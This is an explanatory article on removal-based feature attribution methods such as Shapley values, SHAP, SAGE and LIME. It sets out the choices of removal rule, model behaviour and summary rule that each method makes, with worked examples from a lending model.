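# Removal-based explanation: which question does each feature attribution method answer?

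## What are Shapley values, and why are they said to answer the wrong question?

A predictive model is a function, fitted to past cases, that turns a list of inputs into an output. A bank's lending model, for instance, takes an applicant's income, existing debt and record of missed payments, and returns an estimated risk of default. Feature attribution scores inputs by how much each contributed to something the model did. The inputs that get their own scores are called features, and each feature's score is its attribution. In the lending model the features are columns of a table, while in other models they can be words in a text or patches of an image.

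Shapley values are the best-known feature attributions. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants, and researchers applied them to machine learning decades later. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of how researchers test explanations, treats Shapley values as the de facto standard for models that run on tabular data. Critics hold that they answer the wrong question.

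Linear models hardly need Shapley values. Their output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weight on income shows how much the output changes when income changes. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) start from this case and explain why it doesn't extend to the most widely used models, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, which contain far too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the parameters.

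An attribution can be local or global. A refused applicant wants a local one, which explains a single output, such as why the model put this application at 40 percent risk. The bank's auditors may want a global one, which describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. The two can differ. For example, an applicant with an ordinary income may get a score near zero for income even if the model relies heavily on income.

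### Dividing a dollar

Shapley values were first defined for players in a game rather than features in a model. In cooperative game theory, a coalition is any group of players, and a game is a function that assigns each coalition a value, the amount its members can obtain together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used the example of a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. If Ann owns a left glove and Ben and Cal each own a right glove, a coalition is worth one dollar when it includes Ann and at least one of the men, and zero otherwise. The problem is how the three should split the dollar.

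A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in its value when the player joins. Ben's marginal contribution to Ann alone is a dollar. His marginal contribution to Ann and Cal together is zero, because they already have a pair. So what Ben adds depends on who is there before him. Shapley proposed letting the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and paying each player the average of their marginal contributions. Ben completes a pair only if he comes after Ann and before Cal, which happens in one order out of six, so he gets a sixth of the dollar. Cal gets the same. Ann completes a pair unless she comes first, so she gets two thirds.

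For a game v with d players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S.

This rule is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies all four of these properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one, which here is the whole dollar. Symmetry means that two players get equal shares if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, as Ben and Cal do. The dummy property means that a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets nothing, such as a fourth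 person who has no glove. Additivity means that if the same people play two games, a player's share in the sum of the games is the sum of that player's shares in each.

The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three axioms instead of four, because its efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing. Both lists define the same rule.

### Features as players

To apply this to a model, we treat its features as the players. A coalition is a set of features we keep while removing the others, and its value is the model's behavior with only those features.

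In the bank example, with invented numbers, the model predicts a 40 percent risk of default for one applicant. With every feature removed, it predicts 10 percent. It predicts 14 percent with only income, 16 percent with only debt and 22 percent with only missed payments. With two features, it predicts 28 percent for income and debt, 26 percent for income and missed payments, and 28 percent for debt and missed payments. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds in each of the six possible orders of adding them.

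| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 8 | 10 | 12 |

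Missed payments add 12 points wherever they come in the order. Income adds 4 points on its own but 12 after debt has been added, because this model treats a low income as a worse sign when the person owes a lot. Income's Shapley value is 8, the average of 4 and 12. The three scores sum to 30, the difference between 10 and 40, as the efficiency property requires.

Three features make eight coalitions, and twenty make more than a million. In their lecture *Shapley values*, Covert and Lee (2022) put the practical limit of exact calculation at around twenty features. Software for models with more features therefore estimates the average, for example from a random sample of orders.

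### From Shapley to SHAP

Statisticians treated inputs as players well before machine learning researchers did. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the idea to William Kruskal in 1987 and to Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin in 2001. Both papers dealt with linear regression. The players were the predictors, and the value of a coalition was the R² of a regression on those predictors alone, which is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. The scores were global, and analysts could use them to divide credit among overlapping predictors. To remove a predictor, they refitted the regression without it.

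Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied Shapley values to single predictions. Their first version, in 2009, trained a separate model for every subset of the features. According to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), they switched in 2010 to a method that needed less computation, keeping one model and averaging its output over many possible values of the removed features.

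Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods shared a form. Each gave every feature a score, and the scores plus a base value approximated the model's output. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single case. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one set of scores of this form, the Shapley values, has three properties they considered desirable. The scores must add up to the output exactly. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. They concluded that any method of this form that yields other scores violates the first or third property.

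That theorem shows that the Shapley values are unique for a given game, but it does not determine which game to use. A different game yields different Shapley values, which are also unique and have all the same properties.

### Why a model needs a rule for missing features

When the players are people, the game usually exists already. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If one employee stays home, the company still makes some profit, and an accountant can look it up.

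A lending model, by contrast, is a function of income, debt and missed payments, and it has no output for income alone. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone had to decide what should stand in for debt and missed payments before the example could give 14 percent for "income kept, the rest removed." That figure cannot be found just by inspecting the model. A convention for filling such gaps is called a removal rule. The rule might be to use a fixed value, average over many values, or train a new model without the feature.

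How we define a missing feature can reverse the sign of its score, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose a linear model lowers the predicted risk by half a percentage point for every extra $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $30,000. If missing income means an income of zero, the applicant's income contributes −15 points to the predicted risk. If it means the average income in the data, say $50,000, the same income contributes +10 points.

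SHAP had this ambiguity from the start. Lundberg and Lee defined a coalition's value as the model's average output over cases with the same values for the kept features. That average is hard to estimate, so they proposed a practical shortcut that treats the features as independent. When features are correlated, as income and debt surely are, the definition and the shortcut define different games.

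### The dispute

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values do not suit the purposes people want explanations for. Depending on the removal rule, they write, the scores either can credit features the model never uses or depend on running the model on inputs unlike any in the data. Under either rule, the averaging suits models whose features act separately better than models whose features interact. They also consider what people want to know. A refused applicant may want to know why they were refused when they expected a different outcome, or what to change before applying again, and an auditor may want to judge whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues find Shapley values poorly suited to all of these purposes and advise against them outside "narrowly constrained settings where they admit a clear interpretation". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*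 (2026) also reports critical flaws in the most common definition of Shapley values for explaining models, though its remedy keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the game it is applied to.

The defence, here called the pluralist reply, is that Shapley values answer a definite question, and that a method is at fault only when someone uses it to answer a different one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) made this reply to Kumar and colleagues in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that the rival removal rules are each meaningful in the right setting. In their examples, a loan applicant needs scores that describe the bank's particular model, whereas a biologist searching for the genes behind a drug response needs scores that reflect how the genes vary together. Covert and colleagues extend the idea to 26 methods, which differ in how they remove features, what model behaviour they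 examine and how they summarise the effects. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who created SHAP, are co-authors of both papers, but others share the view. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question.

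## Which three choices define a removal-based explanation?

To defend the pluralist reply, we need a way to state the question each method answers. Covert and colleagues provide one for methods that remove features from a model and measure what changes. They call these methods removal-based explanations and define each by three choices: a removal rule, a model behaviour and a summary rule. The model behaviour is the quantity we measure as features are removed, such as one prediction or the error over a whole dataset. The summary rule condenses the results for all subsets of features into one score per feature or a short list of features.

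The bank example watched one applicant's predicted risk, summarised it with Shapley values and left the removal rule unstated.

### Three functions

The removal rule replaces the model f(x) with a function F(x, S), which takes a coalition S as well as the input x. F must depend only on the features in S, so if two inputs x and x′ have the same values for those features, then F(x, S) = F(x′, S). For example, once we remove debt and missed payments, two applicants with the same income must get the same output, even if one is deep in debt. With most removal rules, F also equals the original model when no features are removed, so F(x, D) = f(x), where D is the set of all features.

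These conditions are easy to meet. A rule that returned 7 percent whenever any feature was missing would satisfy both. The conditions define removal, but we need further argument to show which way of removing a feature is sensible.

The model behaviour turns F into a game u(S), with one number for each coalition. For a single prediction, u(S) is F(x, S). The summary rule turns the game into the scores or the list. The Shapley formula is one such rule, and a simpler one scores feature i by u(D) − u(D without i), the drop from removing that feature alone. In the bank example, the simpler rule gives 12 points for income, 14 for debt and 12 for missed payments. The Shapley values were 8, 10 and 12. Debt now ranks first instead of missed payments, although F and u are unchanged.

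Any removal rule can go with any behaviour and any summary rule, and a score is undefined until someone has picked all three.

### Ten methods and their choices

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, lists the choices behind all 26 methods. The table below shows ten of these methods, which come from quite different areas of machine learning.

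Three of the ten methods were designed for images. Occlusion covers one patch of a picture and records how far the model's score for, say, "dog" falls. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the score. Meaningful Perturbations searches for a small region that lowers the score as much as possible when blurred. L2X trains a second network to pick the few features that best reproduce the model's output. The permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model performs, while leave-one-covariate-out trains a new model without that column. SAGE uses Shapley values to divide a model's performance over a whole dataset. KernelSHAP is the practical implementation of SHAP.

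Two removal rules in the table are called conditional and marginal removal. Conditional removal, used in SHAP's original definition, averages over cases that share the kept features. Marginal removal, SHAP's practical shortcut, averages over the values that the missing features take in the whole dataset, regardless of the kept features.

| Method | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
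| SHAP | Conditional (as defined), marginal (in practice) | One prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional | Error over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Error over the dataset | Remove one feature |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Retraining | Error over the dataset | Remove one feature |
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one feature |
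| RISE | Set to zero | One prediction | Average value when the feature is kept |
| LIME (for images) | Set to a default, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| L2X | Second model trained to cope with missing features | Distance from the model's own output | Best subset of a fixed size |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | One prediction | Small subset whose removal lowers the value most |

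Some of these methods differ in only one choice. The permutation test and leave-one-covariate-out, for example, differ only in the removal rule. Suppose a lending model relies heavily on income, but debt carries nearly the same information. Shuffling income damages the predictions, so the permutation test gives income a high score. A model trained without income can use debt instead and do almost as well, so leave-one-covariate-out gives income a score near zero. The permutation test measures how much the existing model relies on income, while leave-one-covariate-out measures how much accuracy a lender would lose by never collecting it.

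SHAP, as originally defined, and SAGE differ only in the behaviour they examine. SHAP examines the prediction for one person, while SAGE examines the error over everyone. Occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary rule. Covert and colleagues find fourteen groups of methods whose members share two of the three choices.

Methods can share all three choices and still give different results, as L2X and the later REAL-X do. L2X trains its feature picker together with the network that predicts from the picked features. The two can then learn a code in which the choice of features reveals the answer, regardless of what those features contain. REAL-X avoids this by first training the predicting network on randomly chosen subsets of features. The table therefore shows what each method aims to compute, but methods with the same aim can differ in how well they approximate it.

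Each unused combination of choices defines a new method, and Covert and colleagues built 68 of these for their experiments. But a new method doesn't necessarily answer a question that anyone has.

### Which behaviour to watch

The model behaviour gets the least attention of the three choices. Most methods explain a single prediction, with u(S) = F(x, S), and their scores show which features raised or lowered the output, but not whether those changes brought it closer to the correct answer.

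To measure a prediction's accuracy, we need the true outcome y and a loss ℓ, a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The value of a coalition S is then −ℓ(F(x, S), y), where the minus sign gives more accurate predictions a higher value. LossSHAP, a version of SHAP, uses this game.

A third option, used by L2X, compares the output for a coalition with the model's output given all features, using −ℓ(F(x, S), f(x)). A coalition scores well if it is enough to reproduce that output, whether or not the output is correct.

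The table gives Shapley values for the bank's applicant under each behaviour, with risks written as fractions and squared error as the loss.

| Behaviour | Value of coalition S | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | F(x, S) | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| Error, if the applicant defaulted | −(F(x, S) − 1)² | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.183 |
| Error, if the applicant repaid | −(F(x, S) − 0)² | −0.042 | −0.051 | −0.057 |
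| Distance from the model's own output | −(F(x, S) − 0.4)² | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

The model, the applicant, the removal rule and the summary rule are the same in every row. If the applicant repaid, all three features get negative scores, because each moved the prediction away from what happened.

One person's outcome is partly luck, so a method called INVASE averages the error over the outcomes that person could have had. If 40 percent of applicants like this one default, this average gives exactly the scores in the last row. If only 20 percent do, all three scores are about −0.01, because the model's prediction of 10 percent with no features is closer to the true rate than its final prediction of 40 percent.

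Global methods such as SAGE, the permutation test and leave-one-covariate-out use the average of −ℓ(F(X, S), Y) over the dataset, where X and Y are the features and outcome of a randomly drawn case. This game is the average of the individual error games, and Shapley values are additive, so SAGE scores are the averages of LossSHAP scores. Averaging ordinary SHAP scores would not give the same information, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. For example, income raises the predicted risk for some applicants and lowers it for others, so its average score can be close to zero even if the model depends heavily on income.

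The distance from the model's own output also has a global version, the average of −ℓ(F(X, S), f(X)), which a method called Shapley Effects uses. It doesn't require outcomes, and its scores can be the opposite of SAGE's. For example, a lending model might add a few points of risk for some star signs and subtract a few for others, even though star signs are unrelated to repayment or to any other feature. With squared error, Shapley Effects gives star sign a positive score equal to the variance it adds to the predictions. SAGE gives it the same number with a minus sign, because all of that variance is error. An auditor would therefore use Shapley Effects to find which features drive the model's predictions, and SAGE to find which features reduce its error.

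Even the scale of the output matters. In the bank example, missed payments added 12 percentage points wherever they came in the order. Some methods use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. On that scale, missed payments add 0.93 if they come first and 0.54 if they come last. Their contribution now seems to depend on the other features, though only the scale has changed.

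### What the games measure in information theory

People often say that attributions show how much information each feature contains. Covert and colleagues prove that this is true under two assumptions. The first is that the model is optimal, so it outputs the true probability of each outcome given all the features. The second is that features are removed conditionally, by averaging the model's output over all cases that share the kept features. For any set of kept features, this average is the true probability given those features alone, which is the best prediction they allow.

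Suppose both assumptions hold for the bank, and let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Most classifiers minimise this cross-entropy loss in training. With no features the model gives a 10 percent chance of default, and with all of them 40 percent. If the applicant defaults, the features raise the value of the game by log₂(0.4/0.1), or 2 bits. This is the pointwise mutual information between the features and the outcome. If the applicant repays, the features lower the value by log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.58 bits.

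Weighting these two results by their probabilities, 40 and 60 percent, gives an average gain of about 0.45 bits. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its average over all applicants is the mutual information between the features and default, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about who will default.

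The same holds for any coalition. The average loss when we keep only the features in S is H(Y | Xₛ), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know those features. So the dataset game is

v(S) = −H(Y | Xₛ) = I(Y; Xₛ) − H(Y)

where I is mutual information and H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know anything. H(Y) is the same for every coalition and cancels out of every marginal contribution. SAGE's score for income is therefore the information that income adds about default, averaged over the orders in which features could arrive.

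| Behaviour | Reading in information theory |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Probability of the outcome, given the kept features |
| Prediction error | Pointwise mutual information with the actual outcome |
| Prediction error, averaged over possible outcomes | Minus the divergence between the true probabilities given all features and given the kept ones |
| Error over the dataset | Mutual information with the outcome |
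| Distance from the model's own output | Minus the divergence between the model's full and partial outputs |
| The same, over the dataset | Mutual information with the model's output |

Except for the first row, these readings are correct up to a constant. The last two do not require an optimal model, because they concern the model's output rather than its accuracy.

No real model is optimal, and popular software such as KernelSHAP does not use conditional removal by default. Covert and colleagues reply that training pushes models towards the optimum, so the scores approximate these quantities. How closely they do so depends on the model, but can be partly checked. Extra features can never reduce mutual information, so if adding a feature increases a model's error over the dataset by more than sampling noise, as it would for the star-sign model, one of the assumptions has failed.

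Assuming an optimal model also removes the distinction between a feature's information about the model's output and its information about the outcome. If the output is the true probability, the two are the same, and the scores describe only the data. The distinction matters to auditors because they search for a model's mistakes and so are interested in the cases where the assumption is false.

For models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, the connection to mutual information is weaker. With squared error, the dataset game measures how much of the variance in the outcome the kept features explain, much like the R² games statisticians had used for linear regression. Converting explained variance into mutual information requires further assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and Covert and colleagues consider it safer to speak of variances.

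### Mill's method of difference

Covert and colleagues argue that all removal-based explanations use an old form of reasoning, taking something away to see what it was doing, though few of their inventors mention it. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill included this reasoning among his methods for finding causes, as the method of difference. If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the cases differ in only one other respect, then that respect is a cause of the effect or part of one. Psychologists call the everyday version a subtractive counterfactual, as in "if she hadn't been speeding, she would have stopped in time."

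Mill's method is hard to apply in ordinary life because two cases rarely differ in only one respect. It is easy to apply to a model, since we can run the same input twice and change only one feature. But we are then comparing the feature's actual value with whatever the removal rule puts in its place.

Removing one feature at a time works poorly when either of two causes is enough to produce the outcome. If a bank's model rejects anyone with high debt or missed payments, removing just one of these doesn't change the decision for an applicant who has both. Shapley values partly deal with this by repeating the comparison for every combination of the other features, including those where the other cause is already absent.

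Removal-based explanations identify causes of the model's output. A high score for income means that income affected the predicted risk, but it doesn't indicate whether a pay rise would prevent a default. Covert and colleagues stress this distinction because causes in the world are difficult to establish from observational data.

Covert and colleagues also look to psychology for guidance on how to replace a missing feature. In Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, people judge how normal an outcome is by recalling and imagining similar cases, with some details fixed and others free to vary. This resembles averaging over the removed features, but the theory does not specify which distribution to average over. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who mentally undo a bad event tend to change something surprising about it. Covert and colleagues take this as support for conditional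 removal, which gives more weight to plausible alternatives. The analogy is loose, because the studies were about how people explain events in stories and did not test whether one removal rule helps people understand a model better than another.

### Methods that do not remove features

Gradient methods fall outside the framework because they measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, without removing any. Propagation methods fall outside it too. They pass the model's output backwards through the layers of a neural network, dividing it up at each step.

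Some methods on the list of 26 do not fully qualify either. Meaningful Perturbations and its successor, Extremal Perturbations, blur parts of an image, but a blurred region still depends on the original pixels. Blurring can hide fine detail such as fur, but a blurred mountain is still recognisable.

LIME has a different problem on tabular data. It replaces a removed category with a random draw from the other categories, so the replacement depends on the value that was supposed to be removed. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10 percent for homeowners, 20 percent for renters and 30 percent for everyone else, and the three groups are equally large. With housing removed, the output should be the same for everybody. LIME instead gives an average of 25 percent for homeowners (the average of 20 and 30), 20 percent for renters and 15 percent for the rest. Owning a home then appears to lower the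 risk by 15 points, rather than the 10 points we get by comparing homeowners with the overall average of 20 percent.

### Other ways to divide up the methods

Sarpong and Commey use five choices instead of three, which lets them include gradient and propagation methods. Their value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The reference is the input used for comparison, and the path is the route from the reference to the actual input. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method uses, and the conservation rule sets how propagation methods divide the output among the parts of a network.

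They illustrate the reference with a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, adds up the model's slope in each direction along a straight line from the reference to the input. From (0, 0), it gives each input a score of ½. From (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference. In this example, Shapley values give the same scores if removed features take their reference values. Covert and colleagues would therefore call the change of reference a change of removal rule.

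The path used by Integrated Gradients has no direct counterpart in their framework, but it is related to Shapley values. If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by increasing x₁ first and x₂ second, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. These are the inputs' contributions when x₁ comes first in Shapley's random order. Shapley values average over all such step-by-step paths, while Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal path.

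The five choices have wider coverage, but they overlap. If absent features take their reference values, choosing the reference also determines the value function. Sarpong and Commey point out that for methods like occlusion, the perturbation distribution serves the same function as the removal rule. The five choices also cover only scores for single predictions, so SAGE appears as a borderline case and the choice between explaining the prediction and explaining the error largely disappears.

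A disagreement between two methods can tell us about the model even if the methods don't share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. The conclusion that all four must match is too strong. For a linear model, setting removed features to their averages gives the same result as marginal removal, so if the two rules disagree, the model is not linear.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, build attributions up from the simplest possible models. Their building block is a model that outputs 1 if the input lies inside a certain box and 0 otherwise. They first decide what score each feature should get for every such box. Sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model, so if scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores, and nearly identical models get nearly identical scores, then the scores for the boxes fix the scores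 for everything else. The result is

φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y)

Here φⱼ is the score of feature j, and μⱼ,ₓ is a set of weights, possibly negative, over all possible inputs y. Choosing an attribution method means choosing these weights for each feature. For instance, if the weights for income follow the distribution of cases that share the applicant's income, income's score is the average prediction for people with that income. Conditional removal gives the same value when we keep only income.

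This formula reduces three choices to one, but because it is linear in the model and squared error is not, it leaves out SAGE and every other method based on error. Raw gradients do not fit either, since two models can have almost the same outputs and very different slopes. The formula also permits scores that few people would accept. In Taimeskhanov and Garreau's introductory example with two features, each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly from 0 to 1. If the model always outputs 1, both features score 1, although the model uses neither. Their Shapley values would be zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau knowingly give up the guarantee that unused features score zero, because they consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They prove that any method that satisfies three common axioms must behave much like multiplying each input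 by its gradient when the model is nearly linear.

The scheme in *GRANITE* (2026), adapted from work by Enouen and Liu, is closer to the original three choices. It has a masking step, a behaviour step and an interaction step. The interaction step replaces the summary rule and allows scores for groups of features as well as single ones. In the bank example, income alone adds 4 points to the predicted risk and debt alone adds 6, but together they add 18. An explanation that allows for interactions can report the extra 8 points as a joint effect, while the Shapley value splits them equally between income and debt.

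## What does it mean to take a feature away?

Researchers argue more about the removal rule than about the model behaviour or the summary rule. Most methods use one of four removal rules, each of which answers a different question: baseline removal, marginal removal, conditional removal or retraining.

### Four rules and their formulas

In the formulas below, xₛ is the values of the kept features in the case we want to explain, X is a case drawn at random from the data, and X₋ₛ is that random case's values of the removed features.

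Baseline removal takes the missing values from a fixed reference case r:

F(x, S) = f(xₛ, r₋ₛ)

The scores explain why the model's output for this case differs from its output for the reference case. For example, a refused applicant might want a comparison with someone the bank only just approved. The rule needs one run of the model per coalition and no data, but someone has to choose the reference. A feature that already has its reference value always scores zero. If black is the reference for images, every black pixel scores zero, even if the model recognises a panda by its black patches.

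Marginal removal borrows the missing values from other cases:

F(x, S) = E[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)]

To remove debt and missed payments, we keep the applicant's income, copy the other two values from a random applicant, run the model, and average over many such draws. The result is the model's average output when we set some inputs and let the others vary as usual. We need only the model and a sample of cases. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws each missing value separately, which also breaks the links among the removed features. That makes the combinations even less realistic, but the analysts in the *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* study rated this version the clearest.

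Conditional removal averages the output over cases that match this one on the kept features:

F(x, S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]

One way to take features away is to use the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the remaining features. This is hard to compute because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, an exact calculation with d features requires 2ᵈ different distributions, one for each subset of features.

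Retraining uses a new model, fₛ, fitted to the kept features alone:

F(x, S) = fₛ(xₛ)

When we remove features by retraining without them, the scores show how much each feature helps predict the outcome, and they hardly depend on the model we started with. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the target of leave-one-covariate-out as the lowest error achievable without the feature minus the lowest error achievable with it, which doesn't involve any particular model. Retraining requires the true outcomes as well as the features, and retraining on every subset of ten features takes about a thousand models.

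### A feature the model never reads

Removal rules can give different results even for a very small model. Suppose X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are equal 90 percent of the time. Then (1, 1) and (0, 0) each make up 45 percent of cases, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 5 percent. The model outputs X1 and does not use X2. We want to explain its output of 1 for the case (1, 1).

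| Removal rule | Neither kept | Only X1 kept | Only X2 kept | Both kept | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Two features can be added in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two marginal contributions. With a baseline of zero, X1 raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second, and X2 never changes the output. With marginal removal, the model outputs 0.5 on average when we remove X1, because half of all cases have X1 = 1. Keeping X2 doesn't change that average, so X1 adds 0.5 in both orders.

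Conditional removal gives a different value to X2 alone. Among cases with X2 = 1, 90 percent also have X1 = 1, so the average output is 0.9. The scores are then

φ₁ = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3

φ₂ = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2

Each pair of scores is the right answer to some question. If we ask why the model outputs 1 here when it outputs 0 for the all-zero case, X1 accounts for the whole difference, so (1, 0) is correct. If we ask how far each input moves the model from its average output, X1 moves it by 0.5 and X2 by 0. If we ask how much we can learn about the output from each feature, X2 should get some credit, because seeing X2 = 1 lets us guess the output with 90 percent confidence.

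The scores for retraining depend on what the model is supposed to predict. If the outcome always equals X1, a new model trained on X2 alone outputs 0.9, and the scores are 0.3 and 0.2 again. If the outcome always equals X2 and whoever built the model picked the wrong column, a model trained on X1 alone outputs 0.9 and one trained on X2 alone outputs 1. If we keep the original model for the full coalition, X1 then scores 0.2 and X2 scores 0.3. The feature the model ignores gets the higher score, which is useful to someone deciding which column to collect but misleading to someone debugging the model.

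When a model has learned its task well, retraining and conditional removal should agree. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether someone had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The resulting scores matched the original forest's conditional scores.

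### The causal case for marginal removal

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP's original definition was wrong and that marginal removal, the shortcut SHAP uses in practice, is the correct way to remove a feature.

The argument relies on Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't make rain more likely. Pearl writes the probability of rain when we observe a low reading as P(rain | reading = low), and the probability when we force the reading low as P(rain | do(reading = low)). Janzing and colleagues say that an explanation of a model should use the second kind of probability, since we want to know what each input does to the output.

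They then separate an applicant's real features from the numbers someone types into the model. In real life, income and debt affect each other. On the form, changing the income box leaves the debt box alone. So when we set some inputs, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and

E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)] = E[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)]

which is marginal removal. We don't need to know what causes what in the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

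Their main example is the two-feature model above with 100 percent agreement instead of 90. Conditional removal then gives X1 and X2 a score of 0.25 each, although the model ignores X2. This does not violate the dummy property, which says that a player who never changes a coalition's value gets zero, because the property applies to the game rather than the model. In the conditional game, adding X2 to the empty coalition raises its value from 0.5 to 1, so X2 is not a dummy. Janzing and colleagues reply that the conditional game is the wrong one, because users care whether the model depends on a feature and the conditional game does not show this.

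They also ran experiments with linear models, where they took the correct score of a feature to be its weight times its distance from the average. Marginal scores came close to that standard, and conditional scores often missed it. This is weak evidence, because marginal removal gives exactly that formula for any linear model, and someone who preferred conditional removal would have chosen another standard.

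TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, now follows their advice. It offers two ways to remove a feature, and recent releases default to marginal removal, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The other method follows the branches of each tree. At a split on a removed feature, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Researchers often class this method as conditional, but it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. A tree for the two-feature example would split only on X1, so the scores would be 0.5 and 0, as with marginal removal.

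### What the laws of probability require

Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal with a proof. They begin by observing that most models make forecasts. A lending model, for example, estimates the probability of default given all of an applicant's features, so F(x, S) should estimate that probability given only the features in S. Forecasts made from different amounts of information must be consistent with one another.

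The two-feature example shows how. Treat the model's output as the probability of some event. For cases with X2 = 1, this probability is 1 if X1 = 1 and 0 if X1 = 0. Since 90 percent of those cases have X1 = 1, the forecast from X2 alone must be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Any other number would be inconsistent with the forecasts for the two groups it combines. By the same reasoning, if q is the distribution of the features, the forecast from the kept features in any coalition must be the average of the full forecasts, weighted by q(x₋ₛ | xₛ). Covert and colleagues therefore prove that exactly one removal rule satisfies the laws of probability for a given model and distribution. Their proof covers models that output probabilities and models that predict an average, such as an expected house price.

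A removal method can be consistent with a distribution q other than the one the data came from. Baseline removal is consistent with a distribution in which every case has the baseline values, and QII's rule is consistent with one in which all features are independent. For example, the marginal value of 0.5 for X2 alone would be a good forecast if X1 and X2 were independent. Only conditional removal is consistent with the distribution the data came from.

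The proof assumes that F(x, S) is a forecast of the outcome, so it does not settle the matter for someone who asks what the model computes. An engineer who asks what a program does when we set X2 to 1 wants to know the program's output, not a forecast of the outcome. The value of 0.5 is the program's average output when X2 is set to 1 and X1 takes its usual values. It breaks the laws of probability only if someone presents it as the forecast for cases with X2 = 1.

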